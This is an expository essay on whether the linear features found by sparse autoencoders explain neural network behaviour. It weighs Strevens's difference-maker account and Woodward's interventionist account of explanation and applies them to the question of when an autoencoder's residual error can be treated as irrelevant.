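# Do linear features capture what makes a difference to a neural network's behavior? Difference-maker and minimal-model accounts of explanation

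## Linear features and what they leave out

A neural network is a computer program built from layers of simple arithmetic. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody decides in advance what those numbers mean, so mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a trained network by its internal workings, has to find the meaningful parts afterwards. Its most common method describes the network's internal state as a sum of separate pieces of information, each with its own direction in a high-dimensional space, and ignores whatever the sum doesn't cover. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about when an explanation may omit or even misrepresent something, and their disagreement bears on whether it is sound to ignore the remainder.

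### Activations, directions and the sparse autoencoder

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer then computes a list of numbers for each token, called the layer's activation at that token. Much of this research uses Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of openly available models from Google and Meta, in which the list has a few thousand entries.

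Just as a list of three numbers gives a point in ordinary space, a list of four thousand gives a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, which researchers call activation space. Lengths, angles and directions are still defined there. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. For example, moving along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) leaves the first number unchanged and raises the other two in the ratio three to four. Researchers call a direction a linear feature when they think its strength, meaning how much of that pattern the activation contains, carries one piece of information, such as whether the text is in French.

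Single neurons would be more obvious units than linear features, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). One proposed reason is superposition: the network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example in which two features share a single dimension. If each is rarely active, a decoder with one nonlinear step recovers both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. An activation can therefore be a sum of features even when no linear readout recovers them.

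A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. It learns from a great many activations, all from one place in the model, and it writes each activation as

x = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + ... + e

Here x is the activation, and b is a constant offset, the same for every input. Each d is a direction from a large learned set, the dictionary, and it too stays the same across inputs. Each f is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of its direction on this particular input, and on any one input nearly all the f's are zero. The last term, e, is what remains of x once one subtracts everything else. It is the residual. (Engineers also speak of a "residual stream", the running sum that passes from layer to layer of a language model, which is a different thing.)

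Suppose b is (0, 0, 1), d1 is (1, 0, 0) with strength 2, and d2 is (0, 0.6, 0.8) with strength 5. Together they give (2, 3, 5). If the actual activation is (2.1, 2.8, 5.0), the residual e is (0.1, −0.2, 0). Training reduces the squared length of e while limiting the number of active directions, either by penalizing the strengths or by keeping only the largest few. One autoencoder that Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had about 16,000 directions in its dictionary, with about 60 active on an average token.

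The equation is true of any activation and any dictionary, because e absorbs every error. Only further claims about e and the d's have empirical content. The word "feature" can cause confusion about the d's. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for the internal direction and for the property of the input that the direction stands for. An autoencoder supplies only directions, so someone still has to work out which property, if any, each one stands for.

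### The linear representation hypothesis

This approach rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the conjecture that networks encode information as directions whose contributions add up. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some of the information that a network uses, and the strong form covers all of it. If the strong form holds, e can contain only undiscovered features, noise and errors of the method, and better dictionaries should reduce it to something uninteresting. Neither conclusion follows from the weak form.

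There is plenty of evidence for the weak form, but the strong form has counterexamples, which Lee, Canby and colleagues collect in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Some language models represent the day of the week as a position on a circle. Others represent numbers on a spiral, and one kind of recurrent network stores a token's position in nested shells. A single direction cannot capture the circle of days, because it would order them along a line and put two adjacent days at opposite ends. Two directions can span the plane that contains the circle, but the strength along either one does not identify a day by itself, and the two strengths cannot vary independently because only points on the circle occur. Nonlinear structure, in this sense, is information that no set of independent directions can represent without loss.

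Lee and colleagues' main complaint is that the weak form of the hypothesis cannot be refuted, since any counterexample counts as one of the features it never covered. They propose asking about one feature at a time, and argue that a claim of linear representation is well defined only when it specifies the model, the location inside the model, the feature and how it is measured, and the dataset.

Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how it is defined. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games and tried to read the state of the board from its activations with linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. Probes that distinguished black from white stones reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99 percent in the fourth of seven layers. Someone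 who tested only for color might have concluded that the representation was nonlinear. The choice of layer also matters. The mathematical arguments that training favors linear structure apply only to the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

The survey also separates two claims that the literature tends to conflate. A network has *formed* a linear representation of a feature at a given location if some linear function of the activation predicts the feature with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network *uses* the representation if intervening on it changes the output in the way the feature's meaning would lead one to expect. A successful probe shows that the network has formed the representation but not that it uses it, and what makes a difference to behavior is a question about use. The formation test is also stricter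 than it looks. In Shi and colleagues' example, the activation is a plain sum of two features that share one dimension, but those features would fail the test at a tight tolerance. "Linear" can therefore describe either how information goes into an activation or how an observer gets it out.

The survey's specificity requirement extends easily to the residual, though Lee and colleagues do not make this step. A claim that e is unimportant must specify a dictionary in addition to a model, a location and a dataset.

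### What the residual might be

A large residual might be noise, undiscovered linear features, nonlinear structure, or an artifact of the method. Only noise would be safe to ignore without further argument.

The case for treating the error e as noise starts with a result from Leo Gao and his co-workers. Engels and colleagues report that as Gao's group trained larger autoencoders, the error fell toward a floor above zero. Gao's group guessed that the floor came from some denser component of the activations, such as Gaussian noise. But dense variation need not be noise. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if variation spreads evenly over many directions and an autoencoder may activate only a fixed number of directions, the share of the variation it recovers shrinks toward zero as the number of directions grows. Most of such variation therefore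 ends up in e, even if the network depends on it.

If the residual consists of undiscovered linear features, a larger or more specialized dictionary should pick them up. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports evidence of this from autoencoders specialized for clinical text. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, these autoencoders left a smaller residual, with less linear structure, than Gemma Scope, a general-purpose collection of autoencoders for the same model. The paper interprets this to mean that general-purpose dictionaries miss features of the specialist domain that they could have learned.

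Engels and colleagues tried to measure how much of the residual is of this kind. They fitted the best linear map from x to e on about 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. They called the part of e that the map predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The map accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance of e, depending on the autoencoder. In the middle layers, as dictionaries grew at fixed sparsity, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size. They then trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the one trained on linear error, and its directions were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automated test.

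That suggests the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features, but the gap is only five points. "Nonlinear error" means whatever a linear map fails to predict, and nobody has shown that it consists of circles and spirals.

Part of e comes from the autoencoder itself. Suppose the dictionary is perfect and a feature's true strength is 5. If training adds a penalty of 2 per unit of strength to the squared error, the autoencoder does best by reporting a strength of 4, because going from 4 to 5 would reduce the squared error by 1 but increase the penalty by 2. The missing unit goes into e, which then contains part of a linear feature that the dictionary already has. This effect, called shrinkage, is smaller in newer designs, but Engels and colleagues still found that Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10 percent shorter than the activations. They also replaced the usual procedure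 for choosing strengths with a slower search over the same dictionary. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent and the nonlinear error hardly changed, so poorly chosen strengths are not the main source of the nonlinear error.

A faulty dictionary is harder to rule out. Barez and colleagues describe how a direction for "starts with S" can fail to activate on the word "short" because a direction for that one word has absorbed part of the "starts with S" feature. They add that two training runs differing only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their features. The residual therefore depends on both the network and the particular dictionary. Williams and colleagues argue on general philosophical grounds against expecting one true decomposition of a network. If they are right, there is no one true residual either.

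### Unmentioned, small, or zero

A researcher using an autoencoder may report that d1 is active on French text without mentioning the residual e. This is abstraction, because she leaves out a factor without saying anything false about it. Her report stays true whatever e contains.

She may instead say that the residual is small. Whether this approximation is right depends on how the residual is measured. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists residuals from about 0.13 to 0.40 for autoencoders on a range of text and image models, and treats them as small enough to justify an assumption of sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to distrust even much better scores. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, a single direction accounts for almost all the variance of the activations. An autoencoder that reproduces this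 direction nearly exactly explains 99.96 percent of the variance. When the direction is excluded, the same autoencoder leaves 33.0 percent of the remaining variance unexplained, about 890 times the error implied by the overall score.

Or she may say that the residual is zero, so the activation equals the offset plus the active features. This is an idealization, an assumption she knows is false but makes on purpose, as a physicist does in assuming that a plane is frictionless. Interpretability researchers often stop a running network at some layer, replace x with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and let the computation continue. In the altered network, e really is zero. They idealize in the next step, when they treat what the altered network does as an account of how the original works.

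Linear features can approximate a network's activations well without being a good idealization, because later layers might respond strongly to a tiny residual and hardly at all to a big one. The percentage of variance explained therefore can't show whether the features capture what makes a difference to the network's behavior.

### Changing an activation to see what happens

Testing whether a feature makes a difference to a network's behavior requires an intervention, an experimental change to one variable that affects the outcome only through that variable. Neural networks are well suited to interventions because a researcher can overwrite any number in the middle of a computation and rerun the rest.

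Ablation removes part of an activation, for example by setting the strength of one direction to zero, and then runs the rest of the network. If the behavior disappears, the network needed that part in that setting. If the behavior survives, the part may have no effect on it, or the network may have another way to produce the same output.

An interchange intervention runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replaces part of the base activation with the same part of the source activation. For example, if that part encodes the gender of the person in the text, the output should change as though the person in the base text had the gender of the person in the source text, and should otherwise stay the same.

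Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activation and observing how the output changes. For example, when researchers at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, its answers shifted toward the topic of the bridge.

Experiments of these kinds usually change a named direction and leave everything else, including e, unchanged. A steering result can therefore show that a direction matters without showing whether the residual e also matters. The philosophical theories that might help here are about scientific explanation in general, not neural networks in particular. Applying any of them to the equation above raises the question of when it is harmless to treat e as zero.

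## Strevens's view: an explanation keeps only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science at New York University, thinks an explanation should contain only the causes that made a difference to whether something happened. Scientists may leave out the other causes or even describe them falsely. He calls this theory the kairetic account, after *kairos*, a Greek word for a decisive point. *Depth* (Strevens 2011), a short summary of his 2008 book of the same title, describes a good explanation as the least detailed causal story that still guarantees the outcome, or at least makes it highly probable. His examples come from physics, biology and economics, so using his theory to judge a residual extends it beyond anything he claims.

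### From causal influence to difference-makers

The theory starts from causal influence, the kind of dependence that fundamental physics describes. Strevens takes no position on what causal influence ultimately is, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, several rival theories would serve his purpose. But influence is too common to explain much by itself. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, gives the example of a bulky courtier whose gravity very slightly alters the paths of the molecules that kill a poisoned sultan. The courtier influences exactly how the sultan dies but makes no difference to whether he dies.

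Strevens separates the two by starting with a detailed description and removing detail. Suppose a rock has broken a window. He would first collect true statements that together entail that the window breaks: the rock's exact mass, speed, shape and color, the structure of the glass, the fact that nothing got in the way, and the laws of physics. These statements form a causal model of the breaking if the derivation follows the causal process from cause to effect. Someone might validly deduce the rock's speed from the scattered glass, but this would not explain the speed.

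Next he removes every statement that the conclusion can do without, such as the one about the rock's color. Removing a statement is different from denying it. *Mackie Remixed* shows this with a second example, in which a prince throws a cannonball at a jar and breaks it. Removing gravity from the model leaves its strength open instead of setting it to zero, so gravity might be strong enough to pull the ball to the ground before it reaches the jar. The model then no longer implies that the jar breaks, so gravity has to stay in.

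Finally, he replaces each remaining statement with the weakest version that, together with the others, still entails that the window broke. The rock's exact mass and speed become a range of masses and speeds that would break that kind of glass. Details that affect only how the window shatters drop out, and whatever remains is a difference-maker.

Strevens adapted this test from the philosopher John Mackie, who held that a cause is an indispensable part of some set of conditions sufficient for its effect. The test handles backup causes better than asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Suppose the sultan's mother was standing by with a second cannonball in case the prince failed. The jar would have broken even without the prince's throw, yet his throw clearly broke it. The throw still passes Strevens's test because it is indispensable to a true set of sufficient conditions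 that omits the mother.

Stripping down a model requires balancing generality, accuracy and cohesion, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Generality is the range of possible systems the model would be true of. Accuracy is how closely the conclusion that follows from the model matches the fact to be explained. Cohesion limits generality by requiring that the different ways the model could be true lie next to one another in terms of fundamental physics. Without this requirement, one could weaken "a rock hit the window" to "either a rock hit the window or a sonic boom shook it", which is more general and still guarantees that the window breaks. Impacts by slightly heavier and slightly lighter rocks lie next to one another, but rock impacts and sonic booms do not.

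Scientists also explain some things while taking others for granted, and Strevens calls what they take for granted a framework. Potochnik, in *Explanation and Understanding*, gives the example of a man who is poisoned but survives because of an antidote. If the question is why he survived given that he was poisoned, the poison is part of the framework and the antidote makes the difference. A framework can also contain black boxes, which are parts of a system whose behavior the explanation assumes but doesn't explain. An explanation of Rasputin's death might cite the conspirators' decision to kill him and treat the method as a black box. Black boxes don't have to satisfy the cohesion requirement, but Strevens considers an explanation that relies on them inferior to a "standalone" explanation that explains their behavior too.

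### Why a false assumption can be harmless

Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. The standard explanation assumes that gas molecules are infinitely small, never collide, and exert no long-range forces on one another. These assumptions are false, but Strevens argues that the explanation is good anyway, because collisions influence a gas without making a difference to whether it obeys Boyle's law. He thinks scientists say that molecules never collide, instead of leaving collisions out, because openly denying something everyone knows to be true draws attention to the fact that it does not matter.

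Michael Weisberg has defended a similar idea under the name minimalist idealization, in which scientists aim to build models that contain only the core causal factors behind a phenomenon. Strevens supplies a test for which factors are core. *SIDEs* (2024) applies the minimalist view to two ways of explaining AI systems from the outside: scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and finding a change to the input that would have changed the output. It concludes from a qualitative analysis that such explanations often fail as idealizations. This result does not carry over directly to linear features, because those methods make no claim about directions in activation space.

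Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value of the effect. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes their definition and discusses a similar view about evolutionary biology, that a model may misdescribe chance and migration as long as it describes natural selection correctly. The paper contrasts this with Ernan McMullin's view that scientists may use false assumptions to simplify calculations, so long as they could in principle correct them later. On Strevens's view, these assumptions may not need correcting, because a more accurate description of an irrelevant factor wouldn't improve the explanation.

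Elgin and Sober test how much the prediction changes, whereas Strevens tests whether the outcome still follows. The two tests can give different results, because a tiny error can reverse a close outcome, while a large error may have no effect on an outcome that wasn't close.

In all these cases, a scientist can put in a false value, but sometimes there is no value to change. Strevens's *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* (2017) gives the example of genetic drift, the chance variation in which genes get passed on. No single number in the usual models of inheritance controls drift, so biologists remove it by assuming an infinite population. But if infinitely many individuals have a trait and infinitely many lack it, the proportion with the trait is undefined, because lining them up in different orders can produce any proportion.

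Strevens's solution uses only finite populations. He takes models with populations of 10, 25, 50, 100 and so on, and keeps only each model's rule for how proportions change from one generation to the next. As the population grows, chance matters less, and the rules converge on one that involves no chance. This limiting rule is the idealized model, which biologists conventionally describe as a model of an infinite population. Strevens thinks the convention has a purpose, since scientists read zero and infinity as code for "irrelevant".

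A researcher can treat the residual e as zero without taking a limit, by replacing the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction. A limit would matter only for the claim that e shrinks to zero as dictionaries grow, and the floor that Gao's group found counts against that claim.

### A network that answers yes or no

A very simple network shows what Strevens's procedure requires of an omitted factor. Suppose the network computes

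L = 4a + 0.5q − 2

and answers yes when L is positive and no otherwise. Here a is a linear feature, which is either absent (0) or present (1), and q is nonlinear structure that takes values between −1 and 1. On one input, a = 1 and q = 0.3. Then L = 4 + 0.15 − 2 = 2.15, and the network answers yes.

The full causal model contains the formula, the rule for answering, and the two statements a = 1 and q = 0.3. If we remove the statement about q, the answer no longer follows, because q could then be −10, which would make L equal to −3. But we can replace the statement with a much weaker one, that q is above −4. When a = 1, L equals 2 + 0.5q, which is positive for any such q. So q's exact value makes no difference to the answer.

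Setting q to 0, 1 or −1 is therefore harmless, because all three are also above −4. In general, a false value is harmless when it meets the same weakened condition as the true value. Setting q to −5 would break the derivation.

The explanation still needs the bound on q, just as the explanation of the broken jar needs gravity to be within a certain range. "The network answered yes because a was present" is a fair summary, but it assumes that q wasn't extremely negative. That always holds in this network because q never goes below −1, but this is an additional fact that somebody has to establish. The corresponding fact about a real residual doesn't follow from the autoencoder's equation, which holds however large e is.

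The example also shows why Strevens needs cohesion. The weakest statement about a and q that guarantees a yes is that 4a + 0.5q is greater than 2. This is true if a = 1 and q is above −4, or if a = 0 and q is above 4. In the second case, q produces the yes without the feature, much as a sonic boom might break a window without a rock. Without the cohesion requirement, the combined statement would be preferred for its generality, even though it amounts to "L was positive" and gives no special role to a. The requirement rules that statement out, so the explanation keeps a = 1 and the bound on q.

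Suppose the constant in the formula is −4.1 rather than −2. On the same input, L is 0.05 and the answer is still yes. But setting q to zero makes L equal to −0.1, and the answer changes to no. The contribution of q is 0.15 in both networks, so whether q is safe to ignore also depends on how close the network was to giving the other answer.

For the original network, q = 0 is a good idealization for explaining why the network answered yes, but not for explaining why L was exactly 2.15. This conclusion assumes that a and q contribute separately to L. Collin Rice argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that many of the best scientific models do not divide up so neatly.

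### The case for linear features

The strongest case that linear features provide explanations of Strevens's kind starts from what interpretability researchers usually want to explain, such as why a model refused a request, answered in French, or chose one word over another. A language model scores every possible next token and, in the simplest setup, picks the one with the highest score, so many different activations lead to the same choice. The residual e may shift every score slightly without changing which token scores highest, as q does in the yes/no network. In Strevens's terms, e would influence how the model produces its answer without making a difference to what the answer is.

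His procedure is also easier to carry out on a network than on most of the systems he discusses. Strevens admits that scientists almost never build the perfectly accurate model from which the procedure is supposed to start. For a neural network, that model exists, because researchers have every weight and can record every activation. The derivation is a calculation that follows the order of the process it explains. Researchers can also find out how far to weaken a statement about e by changing e and watching the output.

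Linear features also do well on generality. A "French" feature may be active on thousands of inputs, each with a different residual. If the residual stays within its bound on every input, one explanation covers them all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Strevens's principle that explaining a regularity involves the same causal mechanism as explaining any one instance of it. In the yes/no network, the mechanism that explains a single yes would also explain why the network outputs yes whenever a is present, as long as q stays in its range.

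A feature might count as a difference-maker even if another component takes over when researchers remove it, so that the network gives the same answer. On Strevens's theory, the feature may still explain the original answer, for the same reason that the prince's throw explains the broken jar.

Researchers who make this case assume that e stays inside the region where it does not affect the outcome. To support this assumption, they need to know where the region ends in the directions in which e actually varies. They could put the assumption into a framework and explain the network's behavior "given that the residual stays in its usual range". Strevens would accept this but would still want to know why the residual stays there.

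### How similar is similar enough?

Most objections to Strevens's theory concern its demands for generality, accuracy and especially cohesion. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he never gives a way to measure any of the three. This matters because he allows trade-offs between them. A slightly inaccurate explanation can still be the best one if it is general enough, but without measures nobody can work out how much generality makes up for a given inaccuracy.

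The reviewers add that Strevens may have to prefer James Woodward's theory to his own if his trade-offs apply to theories of explanation. Woodward's theory, which defines causal relevance by what would happen under interventions, seems to them more general and at worst slightly less accurate. This objection is weaker than the complaint about measurement, because Strevens's standards apply to causal models of events and regularities, and a philosophical theory of explanation is arguably not such a model.

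According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strevens's judgments of cohesion are hard to predict. He counts airplane wings made of different materials as similar enough to share one explanation. But he seems committed to saying that two nearly identical rocks, thrown at the same bottle a moment apart, belong to separate causal processes, because otherwise the late rock would count as a cause of the breakage. The entry's objection is that these judgments need a more principled basis, not that they are wrong.

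Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, raises a problem for the requirement that a derivation follow the causal process. He imagines five neurons. Neuron C fires and makes D fire, which makes E fire. Neuron A fires at the same time as C and would have made E fire by way of B, but C also sends a signal that stops B. So E fires because of C, and A is only a backup. Now suppose that A fired, the neurons are connected as described, nothing outside interfered, and the laws governing neurons hold. It follows that E fires, by way of D if C fires and by way of B if C does not. Without the premise that A fired, this no longer follows. A therefore passes the test for a difference-maker, unless Strevens can explain why this derivation does not follow the causal process. Hall finds nothing in Strevens's definitions that rules out this derivation.

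This is a problem for the argument from backup components. The theory was supposed to credit the component that actually produced the answer, but if Hall is right, it may also credit idle backups. A researcher could avoid the problem by recording the activations and checking that B never fired, but she would then be relying on facts about the actual process, which the test was supposed to identify.

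Potochnik objects that good explanations often cover cases that have little in common physically. The Lotka-Volterra equations, for example, describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall together, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. Strevens replies that the equations explain population changes within a framework that takes for granted that one species eats the other. He thinks an explanation that described how the predators catch their prey would be better.

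Potochnik doubts that biologists agree. They use concepts such as fitness, heritability and camouflage without regard to how alike the underlying physical processes are, and they seldom try to eliminate these concepts. This counts against Strevens, who claims to describe how scientists explain things and treats scientific practice as his main evidence. Potochnik would keep his frameworks but drop the idea that explanations using them are second-rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly supports Strevens here, because when very different systems follow the same pattern, it is natural to want to know why, and an explanation that treats the pattern as a coincidence leaves something out.

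The disagreement between Strevens and Potochnik affects how much a linear feature can explain. Suppose a "French" feature leads to French output in conversations, translations and computer code, but the later layers work differently in each setting. Strevens would consider "the French feature was active" a shallow explanation until someone showed why the different routes lead to the same result, while for Potochnik it could be a complete answer to the researcher's question.

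Strevens and Potochnik also disagree about factors that have a small effect. The pull of the other planets makes a slight difference to the orbit of Mars. Strevens allows an explanation to omit this pull for the sake of generality, and he concludes that it contributes nothing to our understanding of the orbit. Potochnik finds this implausible, since an astronomer might be interested in that pull. On her view, omitting it is acceptable for some purposes and a mistake for others. A researcher who drops a residual with a small but real effect on the output could appeal to either philosopher, but only Potochnik would allow someone else to study that residual as part of an equally good explanation.

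### What cohesion could mean for activations

Strevens defines cohesion in terms of fundamental physics, which is the wrong level for a neural network. The same network can run on two physically different kinds of chip, and we would explain its answer the same way on both. It makes more sense to put the hardware into the framework and treat the network's arithmetic as the bottom level. This also avoids the objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that fundamental physics may not describe causes at all.

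One option is to require that the activations covered by an explanation form a single connected region. Researchers would have to be able to move e gradually from its actual value to zero without changing the output at any point. The yes/no network meets this requirement, because every value of q between 0.3 and 0 gives a yes. Another network might answer yes at both ends and no somewhere in between. Researchers who only set e to zero would get the same answer and miss the change in between.

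Hall points out that cohesion has to apply to the whole causal process, not just its starting points. Two projectiles launched in almost the same way might break a window differently, one by hitting it and the other by missing it and causing a sonic boom. Strevens offers a partial test, which treats each way the model could be true as a thread through the space of possible states and asks whether the threads form one unbroken bundle. For a network, a thread would be the sequence of activations from layer to layer, which researchers can record. But for most networks the test adds nothing to the requirement of a connected region. They compute continuous functions, so a connected set of starting activations always produces a connected bundle of threads, even if the later layers handle some of them quite differently. Strevens describes the test as necessary but not sufficient.

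Hall thinks it is much too optimistic to expect physics to supply the standard of similarity. He suggests that the right way to group causal processes is the one that best organizes what we know about causes in a given field, by yielding generalizations that are informative, unified and widely applicable. On that view the neurons' backup would drop out of the explanation, because the route from C to E resembles many other cases of one neuron making another fire, and the link from A to E does not. He admits that nobody has yet worked out a proper theory of what makes one way of organizing causal knowledge better than another.

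Hall's suggestion fits interpretability research well, since researchers who look for features are looking for a useful way to group activations. But applying it could easily become circular. Researchers who group activations by their linear features will find that activations in the same group are similar in that respect, and may then cite the similarity as evidence that the features explain something. To avoid this, they would have to compare linear features with another way of grouping the same activations. For days of the week, they could group activations by position on the circle that some language models use. If this gave simpler and more reliable generalizations about how the model counts forward through the week, it would be the better grouping by Hall's standard.

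## Woodward's view: what changes under intervention

Strevens's theory depends on a standard of physical similarity that he never fully specifies. The theory of James Woodward, a philosopher of science, doesn't need one. He defines a cause as something that would change the outcome if manipulated, which is close to what interpretability researchers do when they ablate, swap or steer activations. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner apply his theory to neural networks and argue that only interventions can show which internal patterns a model uses. Woodward's examples are gases, pigeons and the stock market, so using his theory to judge a residual is again an extension.

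### Causes and what would have happened otherwise

*Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) starts from a minimal definition of causation. X causes Y, in given background conditions, if some intervention that changed the value of X would change Y. X and Y are variables, meaning anything that can take at least two values.

This definition is easy to satisfy, because it requires only one pair of values for which the outcome differs. A large enough change to almost any number in an activation would alter a language model's output, so by this definition nearly everything in the network, including the residual, is a cause of that output. Woodward therefore needs further standards for choosing among causal claims that are all true.

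Woodward thinks an explanation should show how the outcome depends on its causes. It gives the relationship between a cause X and an outcome Y, together with the actual value of X, so that we can work out what happened and what would have happened if X had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an old example of a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't get pregnant. He wouldn't have become pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he didn't. The charge on a long straight wire, unlike the wire's color, helps explain the electric field around it, because doubling the charge density would double the field.

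Most such relationships hold only up to a point. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but stretching it too far breaks it. Woodward calls a relationship invariant over the range of interventions under which it holds. Steering also has such a range. Doubling the strength of a "French" direction might double its effect on the scores of French words, but multiplying the strength by a hundred might produce gibberish.

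On this view, one explanation is deeper than another if it answers more questions about what would have happened under different conditions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a falling body near the ground. Newton's law of gravitation also gives how that speed would change if the earth were heavier or the body much higher up. But applying to more systems doesn't by itself make an explanation deeper. If some generalizations explain a neural circuit in one kind of animal, finding the same circuit in other animals shows nothing new about what the original circuit's behavior depends on. Likewise, finding a "French" direction in a second language model would not improve the explanation of the first model's French. Strevens, who considers generality a virtue, would count it as some improvement.

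### How this differs from Strevens's test

Woodward asks what would have happened under a change, whereas Strevens starts from what happened and asks which statements one can drop while still deriving it. The small network from the previous section answers yes when L = 4a + 0.5q − 2 is positive. Strevens's explanation of a yes cites a = 1 and a lower bound on q. Woodward would ask which changes to a and q alter the answer. Setting a to 0 puts L between −2.5 and −1.5 for any q between −1 and 1, so the answer becomes no. Moving q within that range never changes the answer, whether a is 0 or 1.

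Woodward's and Strevens's theories treat backup causes differently. The sultan's mother stood ready with a second cannonball, so preventing the prince's throw would not have saved the jar. To count the throw as a cause, an interventionist has to hold her behavior fixed as well, while the throw counts as a cause under Strevens's test without this extra step. Millière and Buckner likewise define a direct cause as a variable whose manipulation changes the outcome while every other variable stays fixed. In a network, a researcher who removes one component should therefore also freeze any component that would otherwise take over.

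The extra step helps in Hall's example of the five neurons, where Strevens's test may count neuron A, an idle backup, as a cause of E's firing. A would have made E fire by way of B, but a signal from C kept B silent. If an experimenter holds B silent, as it actually was, switching A off makes no difference to E, while switching C off stops E from firing. So A does not count as a cause, and nobody has to decide which derivations follow the causal process.

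Strevens and Woodward also treat detail differently. Strevens holds that removing an irrelevant factor improves an explanation. Woodward claims only that the shorter explanation is no worse, provided that certain facts hold, including facts about the choice of variable and about what stops mattering once that variable's value is fixed.

### Choosing a variable of the right grain

Suppose someone has trained a pigeon to peck at red targets of any shade and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. The target's being scarlet caused the peck, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue one. But it is more informative to say that the target's being red caused the peck, because this also tells us that the pigeon would have pecked at maroon.

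Woodward calls this virtue proportionality, adapting an idea from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A causal claim is proportional to the extent that it fully captures how the outcome depends on the cause. It can fall short by asserting a dependence that doesn't exist, which makes it false, or by omitting one that does, which makes it incomplete. The scarlet claim is true but incomplete, so it is only partly proportional.

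Proportionality doesn't always favor coarse variables. A variable with a separate value for every shade, along with a list of which shades lead to pecking, captures the pattern just as well as "red or not red", even though it makes unnecessary distinctions.

Some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and a linear feature might fail this standard there. Sunday and Tuesday have the same strength along a direction that points at Monday, but the model has to give different answers when asked which day comes next. Changing the strength may well change the answer, so the strength is a cause. But a claim that mentions only the strength omits part of what the answer depends on, and a claim about position on the circle would be more proportional.

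### When detail stops mattering

Heating the gas in a sealed, rigid container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by about a tenth. The pressure also depends on the positions and velocities of an enormous number of molecules, but nearly all of the many molecular arrangements with a temperature of 330 kelvin produce the same pressure. So once we know the temperature, we can predict the pressure without tracking individual molecules.

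Suppose that coarse variables, such as temperature, and fine-grained ones, such as the states of the molecules, can all affect an outcome. Woodward calls the fine-grained variables conditionally irrelevant if, once an experimenter has fixed the coarse ones, changing the fine-grained ones in any way consistent with those fixed values does not change the outcome. An explanation may then cite the coarse variables alone. In *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*, Woodward (2018) describes this as a license to replace a large number of variables with a much smaller number.

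The condition requires every arrangement of molecules with a given temperature to produce the same pressure. Strictly speaking, even the gas fails this condition, because all its molecules could in principle fly back and forth between two opposite walls and exert no pressure on the other walls. Woodward therefore allows weaker versions, in which the condition holds for almost all fine-grained values, or for all values within a large range that includes the most likely ones.

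Such coarse variables may not exist. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who describe a simple computer model that reproduces the flow of real fluids even though it omits most of the microscopic detail. If the flow depended on that detail, they write, physicists would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer, a situation they call "model chaos". Neural networks could also exhibit model chaos, with every small part of an activation mattering in a way that no short list of features captures.

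Woodward also expects intermediate cases, in which some facts about neurons matter to behavior even when all the psychological variables are fixed. The best explanation then includes both neural and psychological facts. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows for partial cases in which some lower-level details matter and others don't. Similarly, part of a residual e might not matter to behavior, and the explanation would have to include the rest.

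### A criterion for the residual

Let F stand for the whole list of feature strengths f1, f2, ... at one place in the network, and let Y be the output, such as the next token. In Woodward's terms, the activation x is the fine-grained variable and F is the coarse one. Since x is the sum of the offset, the active features and e, only e can still vary once an experimenter has fixed F. The residual is conditionally irrelevant if

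P(Y | do(F = f, e = r)) = P(Y | do(F = f, e = r′))

for every list of strengths f under study and every two residuals r and r′ in a stated range S. P is the probability that the model gives to each output. The notation do(...) marks values that an experimenter sets, as opposed to values that merely turn up together in the data. F must also make a difference to Y, since otherwise the equation would hold for a location in the network that has nothing to do with the behavior.

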